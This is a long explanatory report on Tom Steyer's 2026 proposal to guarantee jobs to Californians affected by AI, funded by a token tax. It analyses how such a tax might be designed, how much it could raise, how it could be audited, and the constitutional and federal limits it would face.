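# Tom Steyer's proposal to guarantee jobs for workers displaced by AI

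## What Steyer proposed, and when

Tom Steyer's campaign published *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), a four-page plan, on May 8, 2026, while he was running as a Democrat for governor of California. Steyer promised that the state would guarantee a good-paying job with benefits to every Californian "impacted by AI," and that a new tax on companies' use of AI would help pay for the jobs. He finished third in the June primary, as Nieves reported in *Q&A* (2026), and the plan never became a bill or a ballot measure.

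Steyer made his fortune by founding Farallon Capital, a San Francisco hedge fund that invests money for university endowments, foundations and individuals. He left the firm in 2012 and became known in California as a climate campaigner. In 2013 he founded NextGen America, which works to mobilize young voters, according to KQED's *Billionaire Climate Activist Tom Steyer Enters 2026 California Governor's Race*. He also paid for ballot measures against oil and tobacco companies, and ran for the Democratic presidential nomination until February 2020. When he entered the governor's race, a UC Berkeley poll showed him with 1% support.

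California lists every candidate for governor on a single primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party, according to the California Secretary of State's *What is a voter-nominated office?*. In March, two Republicans led most polls while the Democratic candidates split the rest of the vote, so the Democrats risked having no candidate in November. Each Democrat needed a way to stand out, and AI was one of the issues Steyer used to do so.

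### From the March plan to the May guarantee

Steyer released his first set of AI proposals on March 4, 2026. DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Tom Steyer's tech and AI plan* that he was the first of the front-runners to offer details on the subject. *Tom's AI Plan* (2026) covers work, data centers, children's safety online and the testing of AI models. Steyer said he would see that hundreds of thousands of jobs "that AI can't do" were created, but he did not yet promise anyone a job. His examples included child care workers, teachers, electricians, firefighters and truck drivers. Truck driving is an odd example, and it seems to be included partly for policy reasons. Steyer opposed driverless big-rig trucks in an interview that his campaign reprinted in part in *SF EXAMINER*.

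Steyer had already proposed the financing in March. He would ask voters to approve a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund, a state-owned pool of investments, and would finance it with a "token tax" on business use of AI. A token is a small chunk of text or other data that an AI model reads or writes. AI companies usually bill by the token, so the tax would work somewhat like a tax on each gallon of gasoline. Steyer credited the idea for the fund to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the idea for the tax to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The campaign emphasized the fund in its press release, *Steyer Unveils AI Plan to Lead the Future, Protect Working Families*, whose subtitle was about giving Californians a direct stake in the AI boom.

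Steyer spent the spring explaining the tax. At a town hall in San Diego on March 31, he told about 100 people that the public needed to own part of AI's gains so that the state could afford to train people who had trouble finding work and connect them to "a real job." Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens* has the fullest account of the evening. Steyer said the details of the tax would have to be negotiated, but did not say with whom. His website already described the tax as "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed by Big Tech." The May plan, five weeks later, repeated that phrase word for word and was no more specific about the tax.

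Steyer announced the guarantee on Friday, May 8. WIRED reported it first, according to the campaign's press release, *Tom Steyer Unveils "A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era" Plan*. Common Dreams, which covered the WIRED interview the same day, quoted Steyer as saying that young people were worried they would never get a job. A day earlier, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had reported that AI was the reason employers cited most often for layoffs, for the second month in a row, and had attributed 21,490 job cuts to it. Steyer's plan instead cites an MIT study which found that existing AI could replace about 12% of the US workforce. That figure is an estimate of what the technology could do, not a count of people who had lost work.

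By the end of May Steyer was talking mostly about training again. At a town hall a week before the primary, he was asked which policies he would use to protect workers. KQED reported that he described a "gigantic" training program at community colleges, funded by a small fee on every calculation by an AI company. On May 29, *Tom Steyer Is Prepared to Take On the AI Billionaires* (Nichols, 2026) quoted him on "real retraining to get people into real jobs." Neither article reports him promising a guaranteed job, though he had published a plan with that title three weeks earlier.

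### The five parts of the May plan

Steyer would ask voters to approve the token tax, and the revenue would support the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund. He would expand unemployment insurance so that families would not have to fear losing a job to AI. He would also create a state agency, the AI Worker Protection Administration (AIWPA), to manage investments in jobs and bring unions, academics and technologists together to adopt rules on AI at work. The California Jobs Initiative, which includes the job guarantee, would set aside token tax money for projects such as modernizing the electrical grid, building and retrofitting housing, reducing wildfire risk and opening new parks. It would also support jobs in health care, social services and education. Finally, the plan includes an industrial policy, a government effort to steer growth toward chosen industries.

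Steyer's plan covers its industrial policy in one paragraph. He named semiconductors, electric-vehicle batteries and pharmaceuticals as sectors in which advanced AI and clean energy could create jobs. As governor, he would recruit leading experts and direct the state's Office of Business and Economic Development to develop strategies for sectors that support good-paying work. In its press release, the campaign added advanced manufacturing to the list and promised to grow these industries "aggressively." Neither document names a subsidy, a tax credit, a site or a hiring target.

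This part is the least connected of the five to the job guarantee. Private companies would do most of the hiring in chips, batteries and drugs, and Steyer proposed nothing that would require them to hire workers displaced by AI. He also earmarked no token tax money for it. But it is the easiest part for a governor to start, because telling a state office to write a strategy requires no public vote. Paying companies to build in California would require money approved by the legislature, and a chip or battery plant takes years to plan and build. A bookkeeper who lost her job in the first year of a Steyer administration would probably have seen little benefit from it.

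### How a job guarantee differs from the alternatives

A job guarantee is a government's promise of a paid job to everyone in a defined group who wants one. If no company will hire a person who qualifies, the government has to find or create work for that person and pay the wage. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls a government in this role an "employer of last resort." It has argued for a guarantee in the hardest-hit regions as a way to prepare for AI.

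Retraining does not guarantee a job. Workers get a course or an apprenticeship and then compete for whatever jobs employers offer, so they bear the risk that there is no job at the end. Politicians propose retraining more often than a job guarantee. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills in the year to mid-March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work, and their two main priorities were better data and training.

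Unemployment benefits replace part of a lost wage for a limited time while the person looks for a new job. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026), a former White House economic adviser, describes universal basic income as a plan to distribute AI's gains equally to all Americans, whatever their need or job status. Sperling objects that its supporters offered it as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness, when the aim should be to prevent it. Steyer took much the same view. At the KQED town hall, he rejected Elon Musk's idea of federal checks for people whom AI leaves unemployed and sided with Pope Leo XIV, who had just written about AI and the dignity of work.

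His documents are less consistent. In the March plan, Steyer wrote that Californians "want jobs, not universal basic income," and two pages later that the wealth fund would pay them "direct dividends." Like a basic income, such a dividend goes to people whether or not they work. It differs mainly in size. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and Fortune (2026) puts the 2026 payment at $1,200, or $100 a month. Nobody could live on that, so a person can favor the dividend and oppose a basic income without contradiction. But the job guarantee and the dividend would still draw on the same tax. California has nearly 40 million people, and paying each of them as much as Alaska does would cost about $48 billion a year, in addition to the cost of the jobs.

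The May plan does not mention dividends, but the campaign text Nichols quoted at the end of that month still listed "cash dividends" first among the uses of the fund.

### Was he the first?

Steyer said that California would become the first major economy in the world to guarantee good jobs to workers affected by AI. Common Dreams described the proposal as "a first for a statewide candidate," referring to a wealth fund that AI companies would pay into and that would finance jobs. The record weighs against the broader claim that no statewide candidate before Steyer had offered a job guarantee, and it is unclear whether any had offered one as an answer to AI.

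Job guarantees are an old idea on the American left, and presidential candidates have run on them without reference to AI. Bernie Sanders included one in his 2020 platform. Cory Booker, who also sought the Democratic nomination that year, had proposed a federal pilot program in 2018. On February 12, 2026, he introduced the Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026 with Senators Jeff Merkley and Elizabeth Warren. The bill, whose title does not mention AI, would give grants to local job guarantee programs. Steyer also had a jobs plan when he ran for president in 2020, but his campaign presented it as a climate policy that would make jobs greener, safer and better paid.

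Ashwani Jain, who ran for governor of Maryland in 2022, had already promised in May 2021 to guarantee a job to anyone in the state who was unemployed and needed one, according to OnTheIssues' *Ashwani Jain Jobs*. His promise was broader than Steyer's because people did not have to show why they had lost their jobs.

The closest earlier proposal on AI came less than three weeks before Steyer's. On April 20, 2026, the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party that backs many Democrats, adopted *The Working Families Guarantee*, a platform that includes "a national jobs program to place workers in union jobs." Its signers included candidates for the US Senate in Colorado, Kentucky and Maine, who run statewide as candidates for governor do. The party's page does not mention AI, but NOTUS's *The Working Families Party Wants Democrats to Embrace a Jobs Program* (2026) reports that fear of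 AI job losses helped lead the party to include the program. The program may not amount to a guarantee, since it could place workers in jobs without having a place for everyone who asks. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) notes that the platform does not specify how the program would work.

Other politicians proposed parts of the idea. In early March, *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was drafting a tax on AI companies' revenue, along with federal support for states and cities to hire displaced workers. His draft was close to Steyer's design but did not promise any individual a job. In *Labor Shift* (2026), Francesca Hong's campaign for governor of Wisconsin proposed barring companies with state tax credits or contracts from laying people off because of AI unless they provided for at least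 one new job in the state at equal or better pay. Hong also proposed retraining and a trust fund, but no job guarantee.

Steyer appears to have been the first candidate for governor to promise jobs specifically to people affected by AI, and the first to tie that promise to a tax on AI.

### What the plan leaves out

Anyone who wanted to turn the May plan into law would have had to supply most of the numbers.

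| Item | What the campaign's May documents contain |
|---|---|
| Tax rate | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data, with no figure |
| Wage | "Good-paying," with unspecified benefits |
| Eligibility rule | "Impacted by AI," with no definition or test |
| Number of places | None in the plan; "hundreds of thousands" of jobs in the press release |
| Budget | None |
| Start date | None |

Some of this is normal for a campaign document, and Steyer had said in San Diego that the tax was still negotiable. The missing eligibility rule is the most serious problem. The figure in the press release is an estimate of how many jobs the state's projects would create, but a guarantee has to provide a job for every qualifying person who asks for one. Until someone decides who qualifies, nobody can work out how many jobs that would be, so nobody can set a budget or the tax rate needed to cover it.

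## The token tax: what would be taxed and how much it could raise

Tom Steyer's campaign proposed that companies pay a fraction of a cent per "unit of data" but never defined the unit. The revenue depends far more on that definition than on the exact fraction.

The name of the tax suggests that the unit is one token. If the rate were a tenth of a cent per token, the tax on a million tokens would be $1,000. *The Token Tax* (2025), a study of how AI models handle different languages, puts the 2025 price of a million tokens of English text from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at $5 to $20. The tax would have been 50 to 200 times that price, and hardly anyone would have kept buying. At a tenth of a cent per thousand tokens, the tax would add only $1 per million tokens. At a tenth of a cent per million tokens, it would be too small to notice.

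The newsletter writer ranbeer estimated that in late 2025 AI companies processed about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month through their APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. At that rate, the total would be about 18 quadrillion a year. This rough figure covers the whole market, not just California, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Unit that carries a tax of 0.1 cents | Tax per million tokens | Yearly revenue on 18 quadrillion tokens, if nobody cut back |
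|---|---|---|
| One token | $1,000 | $18 trillion |
| 1,000 tokens | $1 | $18 billion |
| 1 million tokens | 0.1 cents | $18 million |

All three readings fit Steyer's words, and so does a much smaller fraction of a cent per token. At 0.0001 cents per token, the tax is again $1 per million. Until a law sets the rate, either per million tokens or as a percentage, nobody can say whether the tax would be a modest fee or effectively a ban.

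### Amodei's 3% and Cuban's 50 cents

Steyer credited the idea to Dario Amodei, but Amodei had proposed something different. In 2025 he suggested that whenever a language model earns revenue, 3% should go to the government for redistribution. People call this a token tax, but it would be based on revenue, not the number of tokens. The Decoder quoted Amodei as saying, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," though he thought it a reasonable solution. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he was thinking of a federal tax.

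In a later essay, from June 2026, Amodei proposed "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Fortune reported that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for them. Steyer took the token tax idea from Amodei, who was open to paying out the proceeds as cash, and tied it to a job guarantee.

Mark Cuban, the billionaire investor, proposed a true per-token tax in May, shortly after Steyer published his plan. His rate was less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A tenth of a cent per token, or $1,000 per million, would be more than 2,000 times as much. Cuban would tax commercial AI providers and exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. He expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire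 Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. The arithmetic is plausible, since 50 cents per million on ranbeer's 18 quadrillion tokens comes to $9 billion, but ranbeer's figure covers the whole market, and a federal tax might not reach all of it.

In late April, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, had suggested a 10% surcharge on token charges. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he argued that the government should put the money in a "lockbox" first and decide later how to support displaced workers. Steyer instead chose the spending first and left the tax for later.

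### A fixed sum or a share of the bill

These proposals would tax tokens in one of two ways. Under a fixed tax per token, the AI company multiplies the number of tokens it has processed for a customer by the rate and sends that amount to the government, whatever the tokens' price. Under a percentage tax, the company sends the government a share of what it has charged the customer, as a shop does with sales tax.

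Take a company that uses a billion tokens a month. The table shows what it would owe at three prices.

| Price per million tokens | Monthly bill | Tax at 50 cents per million | Tax at 3% of the bill | Tax at 10% of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20,000 | $500 | $600 | $2,000 |
| $5 | $5,000 | $500 | $150 | $500 |
| $0.50 | $500 | $500 | $15 | $50 |

The fixed sum equals 2.5% of the price of the most expensive tokens and 100% of the price of the cheapest. It would fall hardest on routine, high-volume work done with small models, such as sorting email, and would barely affect a law firm that pays for the best model available.

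A percentage tax would also be hard to apply to some uses. Many people use a chatbot for free, so there is no bill to tax. Others pay a flat monthly subscription, and the state would have to tax the whole subscription or work out what part of it paid for tokens. A company that builds a model and uses it in its own products may never bill itself for the tokens. A fixed tax per token would cover all of these uses if someone could count the tokens.

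### What California could collect

The tax's revenue is easier to estimate from a percentage of sales, because sales figures are easier to find than token counts. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $100 billion by July 2026. At Amodei's rate of 3%, a tax on all of it would raise $3 billion.

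California would probably raise much less. If the state can tax only sales to customers in California, and those customers account for about 14% of sales, matching the state's share of the US economy, then taxable sales would be $14 billion and the tax would raise $420 million a year. Even this estimate may be too high, because the $100 billion includes sales outside the United States. If half the sales were foreign, taxable sales would drop to $7 billion.

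| Tax rate | On all $100 billion | On a 14% share | On a 7% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $140 million | $70 million |
| 3% | $3 billion | $420 million | $210 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1.4 billion | $700 million |
| 35% | $35 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

These figures assume that sales hold steady for a year, that the state exempts nobody and that customers do not cut back. The last assumption is reasonable at 1% but hard to believe at 35%. Other omissions make the estimate too low. Todd's total leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and every smaller AI company, and California has many software firms that probably use more AI than the average business. Allowing for these could plausibly double or triple the estimate.

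The revenue would still be small compared with what Steyer promised. A 3% tax on a 14% share, or $14 billion of sales, would raise $420 million, about $10.50 per Californian. If each job cost the state $100,000 a year, that would pay for 4,200 jobs, while the campaign referred to hundreds of thousands in its press release. The state would need $20 billion a year to fund 200,000 such jobs, which is more than the total sales it would be taxing.

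The best answer to this is that revenue could grow. If AI sales grew tenfold and California kept its share, a 3% tax would raise $4.2 billion. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who sponsored a token tax in Congress, told the New York Times that a tax on AI would grow as unemployment grew, according to TaxProf Blog's post on the interview. That would make it a kind of automatic insurance, because the money would arrive when people need it.

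But revenue and job losses need not rise together. AI companies could compete so hard that prices collapse, and employers could then replace more workers while paying less for AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) found a version of this in a computer model of an automating economy. With stronger competition from rivals and free models, the AI owner's excess profit shrank and the government had little left to tax. AI sales have grown quickly so far, which favors Casar's view, but guaranteeing jobs on the assumption that this continues would be risky.

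### Who pays, who counts and who bears the cost

Steyer called the levy a tax on "corporate AI use," which suggests that the companies using AI would pay it, but the phrase "processed by Big Tech" suggests that the AI companies would. His campaign's press release changed "Big Tech" to "large AI companies" without defining "large." Most likely, a small number of AI companies would pay the tax to the state and add it to their customers' bills. That would be much simpler than requiring every California business that uses AI to report its tokens.

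*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for a machine learning conference, sets out the most detailed scheme for collecting a token tax. The tax is a percentage of what an AI company bills for tokens, so at 10% the company owes 10 cents on each $1 it bills. The cloud company whose computers run the model would do much of the administration. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether the customers are training a model or running one. Under this scheme, cloud companies would also have to log tokens, compare the log with the AI company's own count, and tell the government how much tax is due.

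Irwin and colleagues want these checks because AI companies control the count. A company can split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way. It can also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports, or generate "reasoning" tokens, which a model produces while working toward an answer and which auditors never see. The cloud company would first try a "black-box" audit, which checks the count without access to the inside of the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway, where the government applies "norm" taxes to limit evasion. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its model to outside auditors.

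That last resort would be the normal procedure at first. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved black-box counting or worked out how to set the standard amounts. AI companies would fight hard against opening their models, which are among their most valuable secrets. The system is also weak when the cloud company and the AI company are the same, as with Google. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, which would then be checking its own count.

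Much of the audit that Irwin and colleagues designed seems unnecessary for the percentage tax they chose, and would better suit a fixed amount per token. For a percentage tax, the state can compare an AI company's reported sales with the invoices that its business customers deduct as expenses, which tax auditors know how to do. The token count matters when the tax is set per token or when there is no bill.

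The AI companies that pay the tax may not bear its cost. Irwin and colleagues compare it to a tariff, which AI companies could pass on to employers, who could pass it on to consumers. They worry that higher prices would push out users who can barely afford AI now. How much of the tax AI companies would absorb depends on whether their customers could switch to alternatives, and Irwin and colleagues leave that for economists to model.

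Large customers would probably escape more of the tax than small ones. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) points out that large customers can negotiate discounts, reserve computing capacity in advance or run models themselves. Small firms pay the list price. Steyer presented the tax as a way to make Big Tech pay, but Big Tech's smaller customers could end up paying most of it.

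### Why tax AI use at all?

The argument for the tax is that governments lose revenue when employers replace workers with AI. In a typical rich country, taxes make up about 35% of the cost of employing an average single worker, according to The AI Daily Brief. When AI does the work instead, the value goes into lower prices, higher profits or a rising share price, which governments tax more lightly or not at all. Tokens look like a convenient substitute to tax because AI companies already meter them.

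About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, note. In a companion paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that very capable AI could gradually erode taxes on both labor and human consumption. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that a government can collect from labor, as a share of the whole economy:

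(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable labor income shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of the economy when capital receives 40% of income, and it would drop to 18% if AI raised capital's share to 80%. Actual labor taxes are well below 46%, so these figures are a warning about a limit rather than a forecast.

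But a tax on tokens would replace little of the lost tax revenue. Suppose an employer spends $80,000 a year on a worker, and the government receives 35% of that, or $28,000. If the employer replaces the worker with $10,000 worth of tokens, a 3% tax on the tokens brings in $300 and a 10% tax brings in $1,000. To recover the $28,000, the government would need a rate of 280%. Weinberg meant the 10% rate to roughly match the rate employers pay in payroll taxes, but it would raise much less money because the tokens cost much less than the worker.

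For the same reason, a low token tax would rarely save a job. The employer in this example saves $70,000 before the tax and $69,700 after it. Osmonbekov reported that Bill Gates has argued the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and wants taxes on tokens and robots to correct that. A 3% tax would barely change that incentive. Sam Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla would address the imbalance by drastically cutting taxes for workers, according to Fortune. That would make people cheaper to employ, but it would leave less money for a job guarantee.

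*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for regulation. A tax that discouraged companies from replacing workers would raise little, because companies would use less AI. Steyer's fund would have done best if companies kept buying AI, so a low rate on a large volume suited him better than a high rate that led them to use less.

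### The trouble with counting tokens

Dave Friedman wrote the best-known reply to Cuban's proposal. His most basic complaint, according to The AI Daily Brief's summary, is that the number of tokens is a poor measure of value. A million tokens might produce spam or a valuable piece of legal analysis, and a fixed tax per token would be the same on both. A percentage tax would track value better, since customers tend to pay more for tokens from a more capable model. It would still be imperfect because two customers can pay the same price for the same number of tokens and earn very different amounts from them, but that is also true of electricity and office space.

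Irwin and colleagues defend taxing tokens by comparing it with taxing computing operations. If engineers halve the computation needed to generate the same 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation falls by half even though the AI does as much work, while the token tax, they argue, stays the same. But a similar objection could be made to taxing tokens, because a better model may solve a problem with half as many. Even in their example, the token tax might fall, because it is a percentage of the bill and competition could force the AI company to pass on its savings through lower prices.

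Friedman also objected that AI companies decide what a token is. Each company writes its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and could rewrite it to produce fewer tokens from the same text. Token counts also differ by language. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, Friedman said that Mandarin needs two to three times as many tokens as English, and some languages with little written material online need 10 to 15 times as many. The study *The Token Tax* calculates that text costing $5 to $20 in English would cost $10 to $40 in a language that needs twice as many tokens. Cuban's fixed tax on that text would also double, from 50 cents to $1. A California clinic that used AI to write to patients in Mandarin would pay more tax than one that wrote the same letters in English.

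Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different languages and groups of models. They do not mind if companies write more efficient tokenizers, because that would save energy. Casar proposed taxing either token value or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher sum, so that a company could gain nothing by redefining the token. But if the tax needs a revenue measure to prevent this, it would be simpler to tax revenue alone. A company that halves its token count has to double its price per token to earn the same revenue, and it would then owe the same tax on that revenue.

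Falling prices are the biggest problem for a fixed per-token tax. Friedman put the decline at roughly 200-fold a year for two years in a row. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is 50 cents, or 5%. After a 200-fold fall, the tokens cost 5 cents and the tax is ten times the price. Legislators could cut the tax as prices fall, but Friedman replied that revenue would then collapse.

That last step is doubtful. The 200-fold figure probably describes the price of a given level of ability, not the average price customers pay, since many switch to better models as they appear. The AI Daily Brief itself said in May 2026 that token prices were rising, and Fortune reported in a headline the next month that tokens were getting cheaper while companies spent more on AI. Both can be true if old models get cheaper while new ones cost more to use. In any case, the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic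 reached $100 billion a year during this supposed collapse. Friedman's argument is convincing against a tax of a fixed sum per token, but it is weak against a tax set as a percentage of revenue.

### Foreign and self-hosted models

Companies can also avoid the tax by buying tokens from foreign providers. Friedman called a tax on American providers a subsidy for foreign ones, and Palmer Luckey, a technology entrepreneur, added that the government would have to build a system for monitoring AI use to enforce the tax, according to Wossnig.

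Wossnig's simulation covers both a country that owns the AI and a country that imports it. The main case is Britain, which pays a foreign company to use its models. In the simulation, about 13% of British output goes abroad as excess profit on AI, paid through license fees. British corporate tax reaches almost none of this profit because companies deduct the fees as a cost. A 15% tax on income from robots raises revenue equal to 1.5% of output but misses the AI profit. A 10% levy on AI revenue in Britain raises 3.7% of output, and the AI owner can't avoid it by moving the servers abroad.

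Wossnig concludes from this that Luckey is right about the United States, where a tax on American providers misses anything bought from foreign ones, but much less right about a country that taxes AI sold to its own residents. The weak point is that companies can shift income abroad on their books. When Wossnig let the AI owner record more of its British income in low-tax countries, revenue from a full set of taxes fell from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

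California resembles both cases, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there and millions of their customers live there. A tax on tokens produced in California would encourage companies to produce them in another state, such as Nevada. A tax on sales to Californians would apply wherever the AI company was, but a business with offices in several states could avoid the tax by buying all its AI through an office outside California. It is unclear from Steyer's phrase "data processed by Big Tech" which tax he had in mind.

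Wossnig's amounts can't be used to estimate what California could raise. A 10% levy that brings in 3.7% of output implies taxable AI revenue of more than a third of the economy, while $100 billion is about a third of 1% of the US economy today. Wossnig assumed the size of the excess profit, and the model doesn't include tokens, so it can't be used to test Friedman's points about tokenizers and prices. The ranking still applies, with a tax on AI revenue reaching more of the gains than a tax on machines or ordinary company profits.

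Self-hosting is harder to tax than foreign sales. A company can download an open model and run it on its own computers, so there is no token bill to tax. Cuban would exempt open-source models to protect innovation. Irwin and colleagues want the tax to cover companies that self-host, and suggest research on an international register of advanced AI chips and on monitoring built into the chips. No state could set that up alone. Wossnig cites a venture capital investor's estimate that perhaps a fifth to a third of the startups the investor's firm sees already run on open models, and that about four in five of those use a Chinese one.

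More business would leave at a higher rate. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3% tax, which would not pay for one engineer to run its own models. At 35% it would save $350,000, and many companies would at least consider running their own. This is another reason to doubt that a high rate would raise as much as it appears to.

### Should businesses pay?

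Most of the objections so far are reasons to prefer a percentage to a fixed sum, or a low rate to a high one. The economists Korinek and Lockwood disagree with Steyer more fundamentally. He wanted to tax "corporate AI use," but they favor token taxes on consumers, collected at the point of sale like a sales tax, and would exempt AI that companies use in manufacturing or research. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no part in the analysis.) In one example from TaxProf Blog, the government would tax a person who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not one who uses it to build an advertising campaign, because it would tax the business's profit instead.

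A tax on business purchases builds up from one company to the next. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm and pays a 3% tax, or $3. The software firm uses the tokens in an AI bookkeeping tool, which it sells for $150, and pays another $4.50. The government has now collected $7.50 on a $150 product, or 5%, and part of the second payment was a tax on the first. A large company that did both steps itself would pay only $4.50. The tax therefore favors companies that own the whole chain, even though it is aimed at Big Tech.

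Korinek and Lockwood object more strongly to taxing computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise argues that taxes on AI's inputs, such as chips and data centers, raise costs before anyone has sold a final product. A token tax on businesses is milder because it applies to the AI a company chooses to buy, not to the equipment needed to supply it. But it also raises costs before the final sale whenever one company's AI bill is part of the cost of another company's product.

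Irwin and colleagues accept the exemption for businesses, which undermines their own case. They want token taxes partly to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with AI, but an employer that does so is a business customer and would be exempt. People using AI for personal tasks, such as writing a love letter, would pay the tax instead. Casar took the opposite view when the New York Times put the economists' objection to him. He wanted to tax AI directly because corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

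Steyer's choice makes more sense if one shares his aim of charging the companies that gain from automation. It also protects revenue. If businesses bought half of the AI sold in California, exempting them would cut the $420 million estimate to $210 million. He could have limited the build-up of tax by copying California's sales tax exemption for goods that a shop buys to resell. The software firm in the example would then pay no tax on tokens that it passed on to customers as part of its tool. A bookkeeping business that used AI to do its clients' accounts would still pay the tax and would pass some of the cost on to them.

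## From tax to fund: voter approval, legal limits and payouts

A governor of California can't impose a tax alone, but the legislature can do so without a public vote if two-thirds of each house agree. As part of the 2026–27 budget, it extended the sales tax to some digital software, which should raise $450 million that year, according to *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. Steyer promised instead to ask voters to approve his tax. That would have taken longer, but voters can amend the state constitution, and he would probably have needed an amendment to reserve the money for jobs.

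### Two ways onto the ballot

The California Legislature can propose a constitutional amendment if two-thirds of each house agree, as it stated in a 2023–24 resolution to change the state's spending limit. The governor can neither veto such a proposal nor vote on it. Steyer would have needed the support of two-thirds of each house, which would also have been enough to pass the tax without voter approval.

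The other route is an initiative, which anyone can put on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. An ordinary law needs 546,651 signatures and a constitutional amendment needs 874,641, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. Those numbers are 5% and 8% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, and they will change after the November 2026 election. Either type passes with a simple majority, according to the California Secretary of State's *Initiative and Referendum Qualification Requirements*.

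In 2011, Governor Jerry Brown could not get two-thirds of the legislature to put higher taxes before voters, so he collected signatures for an initiative, which voters approved in November 2012. Steyer knew the process well because he had paid for another successful tax measure, Proposition 39, on the same ballot.

The drawback is the wait, because initiatives normally appear only on general election ballots, and the first general election after a January 2027 inauguration is in November 2028. The legislature can call a special election sooner, as it did in November 2025 for new congressional districts. Without a special election, the token tax could hardly have raised any money before 2029, halfway through Steyer's term.

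### The spending limit and the schools' share

California's constitution limits how much tax revenue the state can spend each year. Under *Article XIII B Government Spending Limitation*, which voters added in 1979, each year's limit is the previous year's, adjusted for population and the cost of living. The limit covers both general taxes and special taxes, whose revenue goes to a named purpose, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 41*. Earmarking the token tax for jobs would therefore not exempt it.

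If revenue exceeds the limit over two consecutive years, the state has to split the excess equally between taxpayer rebates and schools (Legislative Analyst's Office, *The State Appropriations Limit*, 2021). Suppose the state is exactly at its limit when the token tax starts, and the tax raises $420 million a year, the earlier estimate for a 3% rate. After two years the excess is $840 million, and taxpayers and schools each get $420 million. To spend the token tax on jobs, lawmakers would have to cut $840 million from other spending.

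Some spending is exempt from the limit, including debt payments and certain capital projects (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2017). Building a park would probably be exempt, but paying a child care worker would not, so lawmakers close to the limit would have had a reason to favor construction over care work. Saving the money would not have avoided the limit, because under the same article of the constitution, tax money put into a reserve or trust fund counts in the year the state deposits it. The state can spend it later without counting it again. A $10 billion deposit in the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund would use up $10 billion of room under the limit, even if the fund spent almost nothing that year.

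Schools could also have a claim to part of the token tax. Proposition 98, which voters passed in 1988, guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount of funding each year. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) put that minimum at $117.8 billion for 2026–27, including local property taxes. In many years, the state's part is around 40% of the taxes in the General Fund, the state's main account. If the token tax went into the General Fund, schools could claim about $168 million of the $420 million. Their claim would be much weaker if the law put the money in a separate fund from the start.

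Steyer could have avoided both rules by writing an exemption into the constitution. Proposition 40, the tax on billionaires that Californians voted on in November 2026, contained one. Neither the spending limit nor the school guarantee would have applied to its revenue, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026). A rival measure, Proposition 41, would have banned exemptions from the spending limit for new taxes, but voters rejected it, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41*. An exemption is therefore still possible, but it would require about 328,000 extra signatures. It would also take money that schools might otherwise receive, so the teachers' unions would probably oppose it.

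### Federal obstacles

Voter approval would not have protected the tax from federal law, which overrides a state constitution. The most direct threat is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. It bars states from placing "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. Roughly, a state may not tax something sold over the internet unless it also taxes similar goods or services sold in other ways.

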